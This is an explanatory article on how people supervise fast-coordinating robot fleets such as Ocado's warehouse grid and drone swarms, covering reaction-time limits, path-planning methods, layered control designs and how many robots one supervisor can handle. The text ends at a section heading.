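# Human oversight of coordinated robot fleets in real time

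## Why robot fleets coordinate faster than people can review

Human oversight of robot fleets means setting goals for groups of robots, watching what they do and intervening when something goes wrong. The robots may be warehouse carriers, drones or driverless cars. The main difficulty is speed. Robots that share a space exchange messages and change course many times a second, while a person needs seconds to notice a problem and often much longer to understand it. Engineers therefore have to settle in advance which decisions can wait for a person and how to handle the rest.

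Ocado, a British online grocer, runs such a group of robots at its warehouse in Erith, in south-east London. Groceries sit in bins stacked up to 21 deep, and robots fetch them by driving over the stacks on a grid of rails. *Hives of activity*, a 2020 article in the engineering magazine Ingenia, describes two grids, each the size of three football pitches and each with more than 1,700 identical robots. The robots pass one another at 8 metres a second with less than 10 millimetres between them. This speed must be the combined speed of two robots going opposite ways, since The Engineer's *robot swarm runs hive of online grocery activity* gives a top speed of 4 metres a second for one robot. Ocado's control software contacts each robot ten times a second.

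In one second, the software makes about 17,000 contacts with robots, and a robot at full speed travels four metres. In the same second, the person in charge of one grid has time to read a short alert. By then, any collision that was half a second away when the alert appeared has happened, or the software has prevented it.

### Terms and forms of oversight

A fleet is a group of robots working in a shared space or on a shared task under one operator or organisation. A swarm is a fleet whose group behaviour arises largely from robots reacting to their neighbours. Ocado's robots fit this definition badly because a central program directs them, although the company calls them a swarm. Paul Clarke, then Ocado's chief technology officer, told Ingenia that the grid could never reach the required throughput if the robots moved around dodging one another. A dispatcher is software, like this program,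 that turns goals into tasks or routes for particular robots. At Erith the goal is a customer's order, and the dispatcher works out which robot lifts which bin and when. The supervisor is the person who sets goals for a fleet, watches it and can intervene, without steering each robot.

A supervisor can judge an action before, during or after it happens. When approval must come first, the robot waits for a person's consent. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) describes a design for mixed groups of drones and ground vehicles that requires this consent for whole missions. A person must authorise the response to a particular threat before any mission can start, but nobody approves the individual turns. A separate guard close to the motors can reject an unsafe command even when the coordination software can no longer be trusted.

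When a person supervises with a veto, the robot acts unless that person stops it. Engineers often call this "human on the loop", and use "human in the loop" when a person must approve each action. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a layered control system for high-risk machinery, draws the same distinction for small nuclear reactors at remote sites, where the command link may fail and a distant supervisor keeps the power to intervene or shut the reactor down.

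Reviewing a run afterwards relies on records. *SwarmNxt* (Toumieh, Mistry and colleagues, 2026), an open-source platform for drone swarms, takes about 30 seconds after a flight to collect every drone's logs, and it displays the smallest distance between any two drones. Ocado replays warehouse data in a digital twin, a software copy of the grid. These reviews come too late to prevent the collisions they examine, but people can use them to change the rules for the next run.

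A human veto over a robot's action is useful only if the person can use it before the action is over, which depends on how long each step takes. Many descriptions of robot systems present the veto as a reassuring compromise between human control and full autonomy.

### How long each step takes

A drone's autopilot corrects its flight many times a second, and no one proposes that a person should check these corrections. The fastest control loop keeps the drone level. In ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, this loop corrects tilt and rotation 400 times a second, while slower loops correct velocity 100 times and position 50 times, according to *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025).

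Collision avoidance is slower, but still much faster than human review. In the system that Toumieh and colleagues built, each drone broadcasts its planned path and recomputes it ten times a second to stay clear of the others. This calculation, which handles both avoidance and route planning, never took longer than 87 milliseconds, and messages between drones never took longer than 52. Six drones flew for about two hours in total without a collision. They flew indoors in an arena eight metres square, at an average of about 2 metres a second, with external cameras supplying their positions, so the figures show what is possible in good conditions. Each path covered only the next 1.2 seconds. If a supervisor studied one for two seconds, it would expire before they finished, and the drone would have replaced it about twenty times.

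The link to the human operator adds delay. Mehmood, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *ReDrone5G*, flew a camera drone over a public 5G mobile network in Türkiye and a private one in Norway. On the private network, video took 43 milliseconds to arrive on average and a command's round trip took 68. The public network was slower for both. The two sites differed in too many ways for a fair comparison of network types, but both delays were short. Other equipment adds more delay. Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, put motion sensors on a remote operator's steering wheel and on the wheel of the parked car it controlled. Over commercial 4G and 5G, about half a second passed between the operator's movement and the picture of its effect. Getting the car's wheel to turn took up to 60 percent of that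 time.

Human reaction takes far longer than all of this. The best evidence comes from drivers signalled to take over from their car's automation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject and defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the first conscious steering or braking. Across 520 cases in an earlier analysis it cites, the average was 2.72 seconds. The averages of single studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and many of the experiments it lists came out near two. The distribution has a long tail of slow responders, so a system designed around the average fails many people. These drivers also had advantages over a fleet supervisor, because they were sitting in the vehicle and had just been alerted that this was the one needing attention.

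Understanding a situation also takes longer than reacting to it. Psychologists use the term situation awareness for perceiving what is around, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) collects measurements of how long this takes. People who watched videos of a three-lane road needed 7 to 20 seconds before they could reproduce the layout of the traffic, and 20 seconds or more to judge relative speeds. In field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles, remote operators needed about 29 seconds to grasp the situation when the vehicle reported the type of failure, and 162 seconds when it could not.

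Two drones flying straight at each other, each at 10 metres a second, get 20 metres closer for every second of delay.

| Step | Time | Gap closed meanwhile | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correction of a drone's tilt | 2.5 ms | 5 cm | *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* |
| Message from drone to drone (average) | 5–9 ms | 10–17 cm | Toumieh and colleagues |
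| Computing a new path (average) | 14–26 ms | 28–52 cm | Toumieh and colleagues |
| Video from drone to ground, public 5G | 78 ms | 1.6 m | Mehmood and colleagues |
| Command and acknowledgement, public 5G | 98 ms | 2 m | Mehmood and colleagues |
| Remote steering and the picture of its effect | about 500 ms | 10 m | Provost and colleagues |
| Driver's first conscious input (average) | 2.72 s | 54 m | Liang and colleagues |
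| Taking in a traffic layout | 7–20 s | 140–400 m | Mutzenich and colleagues |
| Grasping a failure of a known kind, remotely | 29 s | 580 m | Mutzenich and colleagues |
| Grasping an unexplained failure, remotely | 162 s | 3.2 km | Mutzenich and colleagues |

### Two drones and one second

Suppose the two drones are 20 metres apart and closing at 20 metres a second, so they will meet in one second. A supervisor is watching them over public 5G and has a veto.

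The picture of the two drones on a collision course reaches the screen after 0.08 seconds, when the gap between them has already shrunk to 18.4 metres. A quick supervisor reacts in two seconds, and the command takes about 0.05 seconds to reach the drones, half the measured round trip. It therefore arrives 2.13 seconds after the start, but the drones collided at 1.00 seconds.

The private 5G link would save only about 0.05 of the 2.13 seconds. A faster supervisor would not help much either. If the supervisor took 0.69 seconds, the fastest study average in the literature, the command would arrive with 0.18 seconds left. In that time, a drone can move about two centimetres sideways under the limits that Toumieh and colleagues set on their drones' acceleration (10 metres per second squared) and on how quickly that acceleration may change (20 metres per second cubed).

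The drones themselves can avoid a collision within one second. In the indoor flights, the worst delays were 52 milliseconds for a message, 100 waiting for the next planning cycle and 87 for the calculation. These total 0.24 seconds, leaving 0.76 seconds to move. Each drone needs roughly half a second to move 45 centimetres to its side, which puts their centres about 90 centimetres apart as they pass.

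The shortest distance at which a veto could work is the closing speed multiplied by the total delay, including the half second for the manoeuvre. Here that is 20 metres a second × 2.64 seconds, or about 53 metres. An operator could gain time by slowing the drones down. If each flew below about 3.8 metres a second, the same supervisor could intervene in time from 20 metres. These figures assume that the supervisor is already looking at the right two drones and has nothing to work out. Six drones form only 15 pairs, but the 1,700 robots on one Ocado grid form more than 1.4 million. Slowing all those robots to suit human reaction times would reduce the throughput that Ocado built the grid to achieve.

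Requiring approval before each action works no better at this level. Six drones that each replan ten times a second would generate 60 approval requests every second, and a drone waiting for an answer would keep flying along its old path. Even when requests come slowly enough for people to keep up, reviewers tend to scrutinize them less over time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for software agents, calls this oversight saturation, in which repeated requests tire reviewers until they approve by reflex, possibly with no sign of a problem until a failure gets through.

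### What people can decide in time

People therefore have to act on things that change more slowly than a manoeuvre: goals, limits, exceptions and shutdown. The machine has to do the fast checks. Grosvenor and colleagues reach a similar division for teams of uncrewed aircraft, with people responsible for intent, constraints, exceptions and authorisation while the aircraft handle estimation, coordination and motion. They also point out that US civil rules bar one person from flying more than one small drone at a time without a waiver, a sign of how much attention direct control takes. Returning to direct control when plans fail does not work for a large fleet because, as *HECTOR* (2026) notes, workload and delay grow with the number of robots.

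People have time to review a fleet's goals because goals hold for minutes or hours. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts a plan for the robots, and a person checks how the software has interpreted the terrain, divided the job and assigned the parts to robots. Once the robots set off, a monitoring program checks their timing and synchronisation.

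A person can set a limit once, such as a minimum distance between drones, and a safety filter (software that checks each command and changes it if it would break a stated limit) can apply it in every cycle. How engineers write the limit matters a great deal. When Grosvenor and colleagues trained simulated aircraft teams further, the share of runs in which a team achieved its mission rose from 56 to 70 percent, but the share with a collision also rose, from 2.1 to 3.9 percent. The controller treated separation as one goal among several, so gains on the others could outweigh it. They propose a hard limit that a separate program enforces. People should choose between the two designs, and they have plenty of time to do so before take-off.

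A robot can refer an exception to a person when it can wait safely for an answer. A driverless car at the kerb can request remote assistance, in which a person advises from a distance while the car controls its own motion, although delays build up when many cars make requests at once. Two drones on a collision course cannot wait safely. A person needs little detailed understanding to order a shutdown. A stop command sent two seconds after a collision is too late for the robots that collided, but it can keep the next fifty out of the wreckage. Drones need a way to stop that is safe in the air. Toumieh and colleagues have theirs land, which happens automatically if a drone leaves its permitted zone or its position estimate becomes too uncertain.

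### Why a fleet is more than many robots

Robots in a fleet have a good deal in common, including their software, so overseeing them is not just a matter of how many robots each person can handle. In the system of Toumieh and colleagues, one script installs the same programs on every drone in parallel, and an update takes about a minute. This makes repairs fast, but a faulty update could break the whole fleet just as fast.

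Robots in a fleet also share plans. At Erith, a robot may enter a square only with clearance, and the robot leaving that square reports it free. This rule prevents collisions even when a robot breaks down, but the broken robot still occupies its square. The dispatcher has to send others round it or leave them waiting, so one mechanical fault can become a traffic problem. Similarly, if a drone in a swarm broadcasts a path based on a wrong position, every neighbour plans around the wrong location. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026) therefore separates supervision of each robot from supervision of the fleet, with set routes for passing problems between the two.

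Other faults are present in every unit from the start, so they do not need to spread. Grosvenor and colleagues cite a study of digital control systems, done for the US nuclear regulator, in which the main concern about common-cause failure was a software error present in every identical copy. Once something triggers the error, all the copies fail together. The usual defence is to build the backup differently from the original. Fleets of identical robots running identical software are exposed to the same kind of failure.

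Suppose each of 100 robots has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, one robot fails about every ten days, and two or more fail on the same day about once in two hundred days. One supervisor with a few spare robots can cope with that. If a shared software error causes the failures instead, and has the same daily chance of appearing, the average number of failures is unchanged. But the fleet may look perfectly reliable for years before all 100 robots fail at once, along with the spares, which run the same software.

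## Where decisions are made in a robot fleet

Which machine makes the decisions largely determines how far a fault spreads through a fleet and whether a person can foresee it. One program may plan every robot's route, or each robot may react to its neighbours. Layered systems combine the two approaches, with software assigning the tasks and the robots coordinating their movements with each other.

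| | Central planner | Local rules | Layered system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What data go in | Map, every robot's position and goal | Positions and velocities of nearby robots | A person's missions, status reports from robots |
| Who decides | One dispatcher | Each robot | Dispatcher for tasks, robots for movement |
| What comes out | Moves for the whole fleet | One robot's next change of speed or direction | Task assignments, then movements |
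| What a supervisor can inspect | The joint plan | The rules and the resulting motion, but no plan | Tasks, teams and requests for help |
| What happens when a link fails | The robot gets no new moves | The robot loses track of a neighbour | The robot can continue alone, but joint tasks suffer |

### One planner for the whole fleet

Engineers call the central planner's problem multi-agent path finding, or MAPF. The planner divides the floor into squares and time into steps, and at each step a robot either waits or moves to an adjacent square. *Lifelong LaCAM with Local Guidance for Lifelong MAPF* (2026) gives the two standard conditions. No two robots may occupy the same square at the same step, and no two may swap squares, since they would have to drive through each other. In a warehouse the problem never ends, because a robot gets a new goal whenever it reaches its current one. Researchers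 therefore judge a planner by its throughput, the average number of goals the fleet reaches per step.

A quick way to plan is to rank the robots and let the highest-ranked one choose first. *Scalable Long-Horizon Planning with Staggered Updates for Lifelong MAPF* (Sanjay and Li, 2026) describes a widely used version, Priority Inheritance with Backtracking (PIBT), which plans one step at a time. The top robot takes the move that brings it closest to its goal. If another robot is in the way, that robot temporarily inherits the higher rank and must choose its own move, which may push a third robot. When a pushed robot has nowhere to go, the planner backs up and makes the robot that pushed it choose a different move.

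Suppose, for example, that a floor has six squares, with A1, A2 and A3 in the top row and B1, B2 and B3 directly below them. Robot 1 ranks highest and robot 3 lowest. Robot 1 must reach A3, robot 2 must reach B1 and robot 3 must reach A1.

| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A1 | A2 | B2 |
| After step 1 | A2 | B2 | B1 |
| After step 2 | A3 | B1 | A1 |

Robot 1's best first move is to A2, where robot 2 is standing. Robot 2 could approach B1 through A1 or B2, but moving to A1 would mean swapping places with robot 1, so it takes B2 and pushes robot 3. Robot 3 moves to B1, which is free and on its way to A1. In the second step, robot 1 reaches A3, robot 2 moves to B1 and pushes robot 3 on to A1, and all three have arrived.

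If broken robots had been standing on B1 and B3 from the start, robot 3 would have had no way out of B2, so the planner would have backtracked and sent robot 2 to A3 instead. Robot 1 would have moved forward one square and then been stuck, because no sequence of moves gets it past robot 2 on the four remaining squares. The supervisor would see three healthy robots at a standstill, which the two broken ones had caused.

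Planners of this kind now handle very large fleets, at least in simulation. Choe (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields*, compared ten methods with 10,000 simulated robots. Three of the results for a warehouse map show the trade-off:

| Planner | Time to plan one step | Goals reached per step |
|---|---|---|
| PIBT, one step ahead | 7.4 ms | 19.1 |
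| WPPL, several steps ahead | 1,809 ms | 42.8 |
| Choe's learned planner | 8.4 ms | 42.3 |

WPPL is a windowed planner: it works out several moves for every robot and keeps improving them until its computing budget runs out. The extra foresight more than doubled throughput, but a robot at Ocado's top speed would travel about seven metres in the time WPPL took to plan one step. Choe got nearly the same throughput at PIBT's speed by training a small neural network, which scores the possible moves at every square once per step for all the robots to share. (Amazon has trained models on warehouse traffic too, under the name DeepFleet.)

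The moves of Choe's learned planner are harder to explain than PIBT's. With PIBT, an engineer can trace robot 3's move to a push from robot 2, which had itself been pushed by robot 1. With Choe's planner, the engineer can trace a move only as far as scores from a network with 39,615 parameters. The planner can also propose conflicting moves, which the simulator's fixed collision rules cancelled in the experiments. A real warehouse would need its own check to cancel them, and a person could review that check much more easily than the network.

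Sanjay and Li's planner looks ahead differently. It keeps a collision-free path of several steps for every robot and reworks only some of the paths at each step. It coordinates thousands of robots in under a second and was simulated with up to 10,000. Sanjay and Li also prove that every robot eventually reaches its goal if the planner gives the highest priority to the robots that have gone longest since their last goal, removing any one square would not split the floor in two, and robots spend no time at their goals. Warehouse robots stop at their goals to load and unload, so an operator can't rely on this proof to rule out gridlock.

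A weakness of central planning is that a robot without a link gets no new moves. How much this matters depends on what the robot has already stored. If the robots had stored the paths that Sanjay and Li's planner keeps for them, and the planner stopped transmitting, they could all finish those paths in step and then stop without colliding. Losing contact with a single robot is harder to handle, because the planner can no longer move it aside and has to route the other robots around wherever it might be. Under Ocado's rule that a robot needs clearance for each square, a cut-off robot would stop at the end of its cleared squares and block them.

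### Plans a person can check by eye

A central planner can give a supervisor a complete plan in one place, which a swarm cannot. But drawing the plan on a map helps little. Two robots may use the same square ten time steps apart, so their lines cross although they never meet. A person looking at thirty tangled lines can't tell these harmless crossings from collisions.

Almagor and Lahijanian (2020), in *Explainable Multi Agent Path Finding*, propose cutting the plan into stages and drawing each stage as a picture in which no paths cross. Software follows all the paths forward until some robot enters a square that another has already used in that stage, then ends the stage just before that point and starts the next one. In their opening example, three robots on a ten-by-ten grid need three pictures, covering steps 1 to 9, 10 to 16 and 17 to 23. A person checking the plan only has to confirm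 that no lines touch within each picture, which people can see quickly and with little effort.

A computer can easily cut up an existing plan, but the result may be a great many pictures. The six-square example is the worst case. Its three robots keep moving into squares that another has just left, so every moment needs its own picture, with three dots and no lines. To get fewer pictures, the planner has to look for a different plan, which usually makes the robots' journeys longer.

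In Almagor and Lahijanian's tests, which had at most eight robots, using fewer pictures often lengthened the plan only slightly. On an open map with four robots, going from two pictures to one lengthened the plan from 45 steps to 53. The increase was larger on maps divided into rooms, where one plan grew from 20 steps to 31 and another from 46 to 76. Corridors cause these larger increases. If ten robots follow each other closely down a corridor of 20 squares, they get through in roughly 30 steps, but the plan needs about as many pictures. If each waits for the one in front to come out at the far end, ten pictures are enough, but the trip takes roughly 200 steps. The delay is sometimes useful. *MAPS-X* (2020), which applies the idea to robots that steer like cars, points out that a controller may want to keep two robots from being in a corridor at the same time, and that limiting the number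 of pictures can achieve this.

A plan with few pictures is also hard to compute. Almagor and Lahijanian prove that finding one is NP-complete, even for two robots, so no known method solves every case quickly as the map grows. In *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian (2022) present a faster method that works well in practice but can miss solutions that exist. With 30 robots on a 33-by-33 grid, it cut the number of pictures from about 24 to 6 in about the time an ordinary planner took, but the paths were longer. Their more thorough methods almost always exceeded a five-minute limit on maps of that size.

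None of this suits a fleet that replans constantly. If a supervisor needs five seconds for each picture, six pictures take half a minute, and a planner that updates every second will have replaced the plan thirty times by then. A busy warehouse also tends to send robots along shared lanes, one behind another, and this pattern needs the most pictures. The largest of these tests had 30 robots, while one Ocado grid has 1,700.

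A computer can instantly check a finished plan for collisions by comparing the robots' positions at every step, so a human check adds safety only where people have reason to distrust the software or where the law requires a person's approval. Kottinger and colleagues intend the method for such places, including airports and warehouses for hazardous materials, where a plan may stay unchanged long enough for someone to look at it. Neither study measured how long people took to check the pictures or how many collisions they missed. Drone plans are also harder to check, because paths in three dimensions may appear to cross from one viewpoint but not from another.

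### Robots that follow local rules

Each robot in a swarm senses or receives the positions and velocities of the robots near it and adjusts its own motion, so the swarm has no joint plan. Craig Reynolds, a computer graphics researcher, showed in 1987 that three rules are enough to make simulated birds flock. Separation steers each bird away from neighbours that are too close, alignment steers it towards the average velocity of its neighbours, and cohesion steers it towards their average position. The program adds the three corrections, and engineers can tighten or loosen the group by changing their weights.

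Suppose five drones fly north side by side, 4 metres apart, and each can detect others up to 5 metres away. Let a neighbour at distance *d* produce a separation push of 16/*d*, and let the cohesion pull equal the distance to the neighbours' average position. Each end drone has one neighbour, 4 metres away, so the push of 16/4 = 4 cancels the pull of 4. The three inner drones have a neighbour on each side, and the effects from the two sides cancel. All five drones have the same velocity, so alignment changes nothing, and they stay in formation.

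Then the middle drone lands with a flat battery. It leaves an 8-metre gap, which is beyond every drone's range, so the line is now two separate pairs. Within each pair, the push and the pull still balance. If a gust turns the left-hand pair 10 degrees to the west, alignment keeps those two flying in the same direction, and nothing draws them back to the others. After a minute at 5 metres a second, the pairs are about 60 metres apart.

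Every drone obeyed all three rules throughout. An engineer reading the program beforehand would have found a rule for staying together and none for splitting up. The group split because of the drones' spacing, their detection range and the position of the one that landed. If an end drone had landed instead, the other four would have stayed together. Reading the code is useful for other purposes, but to find out what a swarm will do, people have to run it, in simulation or in the air, from many starting positions and with many kinds of failure.

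Message delays alone can change how robots divide up a task. In *HECTOR*, a layered system, robots chasing moving targets follow a local rule. Each robot belongs to a group pursuing one target, and it switches to another group if the move helps whichever of the two groups is worse off. In one simulation, random message delays of 10 to 100 milliseconds led the same robots, running the same rule, to form different groups. They still caught every target but took 41.2 seconds instead of 31.0. A supervisor who relied on the first run to predict the second would have been wrong about which robots would chase which targets.

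The effect of a broken link between robots depends on how they track one another. A drone that sees its neighbours through its own camera can avoid one whose radio has died. Toumieh and colleagues flew drones that avoid collisions using the paths the others broadcast, so a drone that stops broadcasting becomes a hazard. If the group loses its link to the supervisor, it keeps flying. That helps if its rules still suit the situation, but nobody can call the group back.

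### HECTOR: missions, teams and robots

Layered systems are meant to keep the decisions people can follow at the top and the fast ones at the bottom. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has run field exercises with a similar division of decisions, in which a person gave orders to groups of robots and the robots worked out the movements. HECTOR, a 2026 design by Chinese researchers, has three layers. At the top, an operator states missions by voice, text or template. In the middle, software splits the missions into tasks, decides how many teams to form and picks the robots for each. At the bottom, the robots in a team divide the task among themselves and plan their paths.

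The software turns each mission into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and timing, such as "no capture until surveillance is complete". The operator can then step in at several levels:

- add a new mission;
- cancel one that is unfinished;
- change a deadline or priority;
- move particular robots to another mission.

The screen shows a map of the robots' positions, a diagram of which tasks must come before others, and a timeline for every team. A person can follow this much more easily than a list of moves for 80 robots. When requests contradict each other, the software reports the conflict. In one simulation, the operator raised the priority of one task while assigning ten of the robots needed for it to another task. The system prompted the operator to choose between the two orders, and the operator kept the first.

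HECTOR applies these requested changes only to tasks that robots have not yet started. Its designers wanted to preserve continuity, since stopping a half-finished joint task can also be dangerous. A supervisor who sees a task going wrong therefore cannot use them as an emergency stop and needs another way to halt it.

The main simulation had 80 robots, which completed 32 tasks made up of 482 smaller jobs in about three minutes. HECTOR replanned 12 times, taking 0.36 seconds on average and 0.87 at most. In a similar test, a method that optimised every robot's assignment at once averaged 90 seconds of planning and took 328 seconds to finish, against 184 for HECTOR. Two other methods finished slightly sooner than HECTOR, but one failed in 4 percent of cases and the other once spent nearly seven minutes planning. With 170 robots, one in ten of which failed, HECTOR still completed every task and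 never took longer than 1.65 seconds to plan. Work did pile up, however, and the fleet needed almost nineteen minutes to finish tasks that had all arrived within the first eight.

These results support the claim that the layers keep planning fast, but the claim that they reduce human effort is untested because the researchers did not measure any operator's workload or understanding. They also used no physical robots, and their most realistic test was a simulation of 12 drones on a disaster site. The design assumes that the robots in a team can communicate often enough to catch up on missed messages. If a team splits into groups that are out of contact, its members can no longer coordinate.

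### Federated Single-Agent Robotics: authority inside each robot

*Federated Single-Agent Robotics* gives more of the authority to the robot. Each robot has its own rules about what it may do, procedures for recovering from faults and, where needed, its own human supervisor. A shared layer keeps a register of what each robot can do and passes requests between them. If a delivery robot meets a locked door, it looks up a robot that can open it and sends a request. The second robot checks the request against its own rules and may accept, postpone, negotiate or reject it. If it accepts, it decides how to open the door. Permission does not pass down a chain, so a robot that may ask a second robot for help does not gain the right to command a third.

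The fleet also has a supervisor, who handles matters that involve more than one robot. The shared layer sends some requests to this person for review, for instance when two robots need the same carrier at once. Faults are handled in a fixed order. The robot first tries to fix the problem itself, within a limit on time and attempts, and then asks another robot for help. If that fails, the fleet software looks for a robot to take over the task. The problem goes to a person only if all these steps fail. In one test, a transport robot's gripper weakened under a heavy load. The robot used up its two attempts in 30 seconds, no other robot could help or take over, and the problem went to the fleet supervisor.

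The ladder greatly reduces how often people are interrupted, but they learn of problems late. A half-minute delay is harmless if the load is resting on the floor, but could be far too long if it is slipping. The designers acknowledge that two robots carrying one object must adjust their grips within milliseconds, which leaves no time to send a request and wait for an answer. Each robot must therefore correct its own grip and warn its partner at the same moment. Withdrawing a robot's authority is no faster, because it applies to the next request and does not interrupt an action already under way.

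The researchers compared the design with two others they built themselves. One used a central controller, and the other split each robot into four software agents that dealt with the rest of the fleet separately. They ran each design through 100 simulations with four robots.

| | Federated | Central controller | Split robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 93% | 94% | 84% |
| Faults fixed by the robot itself or another robot | 89% | 51% | 80% |
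| Runs that needed the fleet supervisor | 14% | 32% | 19% |
| Time to reassign or escalate a failed task | 3.0 s | 2.1 s | 5.2 s |

The central controller completed tasks as well as the federated design and reassigned them faster. It requested human help more than twice as often because the researchers had built it to escalate every fault directly. A central controller with better local recovery might close much of that gap, and the researchers acknowledge that the study's main weakness is that they designed the competing systems themselves. As the fleet grew, the federated design maintained its performance better, completing 88 percent of tasks with 16 robots while the central controller's rate fell to 81 percent. The simulator did not model physical motion, and no messages were lost.

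None of the five scenarios cut the robots off from the shared layer completely, so they did not directly test the promise that each robot can carry on alone if that layer fails. The closest evidence comes from separate runs in which the researchers removed only the shared register. Task completion fell from 95 percent to 46 percent, and to 20 percent for the delivery through the locked door, because the robots could no longer find out what the others could do.

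## How many robots one person can supervise

Whichever way a fleet divides its decisions, some problems still reach a person, so an operator has to decide how many robots to give each supervisor. The usual estimate is fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise at a required level of performance. It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without human attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with the robot before leaving it alone again. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, give a formula that simplifies to:

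fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a robot works alone for 120 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the supervisor has 120 seconds free after attending to it. That is enough time for twelve other robots at 10 seconds each. The first robot then needs attention again, so the fan-out is 120 ÷ 10 + 1 = 13.

Now add 20 seconds of waiting to each interaction, perhaps for a video feed to load or for the robot to show that it has followed the command. Each interaction takes 30 seconds, and the fan-out drops to 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5. The robots are as capable as before, but the delay has cost the supervisor eight of them. (A supervisor who can turn to another robot during the wait loses fewer, but has to remember where things stood with each one.)

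The time a supervisor needs to understand a problem also limits how many robots they can supervise. Mutzenich and colleagues give 29 seconds for understanding a known kind of failure remotely, and adding this lowers the original fan-out of 13 to four. Adding their 162 seconds for an unexplained failure lowers it to below two. A fleet that runs with 13 robots per person on an ordinary day could therefore need nearly one person per robot when something unfamiliar goes wrong.

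The formula also assumes that a supervisor with 13 of these robots is busy every second and that the robots need attention one after another. Real requests bunch together, so robotaxi companies cannot staff for average demand alone. In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, Sycara and Lewis cite experiments in which each robot's performance declined smoothly as the team grew. Fan-out is therefore best treated as a rough ceiling, not a sharp limit, for one kind of robot doing one kind of work.

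### When robots depend on one another

Fan-out makes sense only if each robot's neglect time doesn't depend on the other robots. Sycara and Lewis give the example of two robots pushing a box, one at each corner. When the operator moves the first robot forward, the box turns, so the operator has to move the second robot to straighten it, and then the first needs attention again. Neither robot's neglect time can be measured separately, because each correction to one creates work with the other.

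Suppose that each time the supervisor helps one of the 13 robots, there is an even chance that another robot will need help as a result, and that helping that robot carries the same risk. Each original problem then leads to an average of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 interventions. This doubles the work, so the supervisor can handle only six or seven robots. If each intervention causes one new problem on average, the supervisor never catches up, however few robots there are.

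Warehouse robots that share narrow lanes depend on each other, since moving one out of a jam may block the next, while drones inspecting separate buildings are mostly independent. Sycara and Lewis note that independence makes it easy to add staff, because a second supervisor can take half the robots. If the robots were pushing a box together, a second supervisor would have to coordinate every push with the first.

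### Commanding robots singly, in groups or by area

Sycara and Lewis sort commands by how the person's effort grows with the number of robots. Setting a route for each independent robot takes effort proportional to the number of robots. When the person coordinates robots by hand, such as making several drones arrive at a target together, the effort grows faster than the number of robots. Marking an area on a map and telling the fleet to search it takes the same effort for any number of robots.

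| Form of command | Commands for 10 robots | Commands for 100 robots | What the supervisor no longer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot at a time | 10 | 100 | Fine movement |
| Groups of ten | 1 | 10 | What each robot in a group does |
| One area for the whole fleet | 1 | 1 | Which robot goes where |

In *Human-Swarm Interaction*, Kolling, Sycara and colleagues compared two ways of commanding groups of robots. They asked 32 people to steer 50 to 200 simulated robots that were collecting information from scattered places. In one version, participants drew a box around some robots and gave them all a new behaviour. In the other, they placed virtual beacons on the map, and any robot that came near a beacon switched to the behaviour set for that beacon. Selecting robots generally worked better, and it kept its advantage as the swarm grew.

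In the same experiment, human control did not always help. On open ground, a simple program running on its own outperformed the participants. The participants did better among walls and obstacles, where the simple program did badly, but they still did worse than programs written specially for the task. People helped most in surroundings that the programmers had not planned for.

Commanding by area goes further, because the supervisor doesn't command individual robots at all. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which the supervisor draws on a map, marking places to explore in blue and places to avoid in green. The software gives blue areas a value of 1, green areas 0 and everything else 0.5, then scales the values so that they add up to 1. The resulting distribution specifies what share of the fleet's time each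 place should get.

If one area holds three quarters of the total and another holds the rest, ten robots working for an hour should spend 7.5 robot-hours in the first and 2.5 in the second. Fifty robots should spend 37.5 and 12.5. Meyer and colleagues call the command scale-invariant because the supervisor draws the same picture for ten robots as for fifty.

To compare the drawing with what the robots have done, the software breaks both into wave patterns, from coarse to fine. Apart from a constant factor, the mismatch is:

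*E* = Σ *Λₖ* (*cₖ* − *φₖ*)²

Here *φₖ* is the strength of pattern *k* in the drawing, and *cₖ* is its strength in the record of where the robots have spent their time, averaged over the fleet. The weight *Λₖ* is larger for coarse patterns, so the broad layout matters more than the details. The robots send each other their contributions to *cₖ*, and each one steers to reduce *E*. Because *cₖ* is an average, the target stays the same when robots join or drop out. Separate software on each robot handles obstacles.

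In simulation, fleets of 10, 25 and 50 robots steered by the same drawing all matched it after about 20 minutes. When the researchers disabled every robot in one of two target areas, the remaining robots spread out to cover both without a new command. A field test in December 2019 began with four ground robots. Hardware faults stopped two, and the other two adjusted their paths to compensate. In another run, the researchers turned a target into a hazard, and the robots took about 40 seconds to move away. A supervisor who waits to see whether such an order has worked adds those seconds to the interaction time, and the time a swarm takes to settle matters even more when someone wants it to stop.

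These tests show that one command can direct a fleet of any size up to 50 robots, but not that one person can supervise it, because Meyer and colleagues did not measure the operator's workload. Each robot still has its own battery and sensors, and the fleet's ability to make up for lost robots may hide faults from the supervisor. The mismatch rose sharply when a whole area lost its robots, but losing one robot out of fifty would barely change an average.

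### The OFFSET exercise at Fort Campbell

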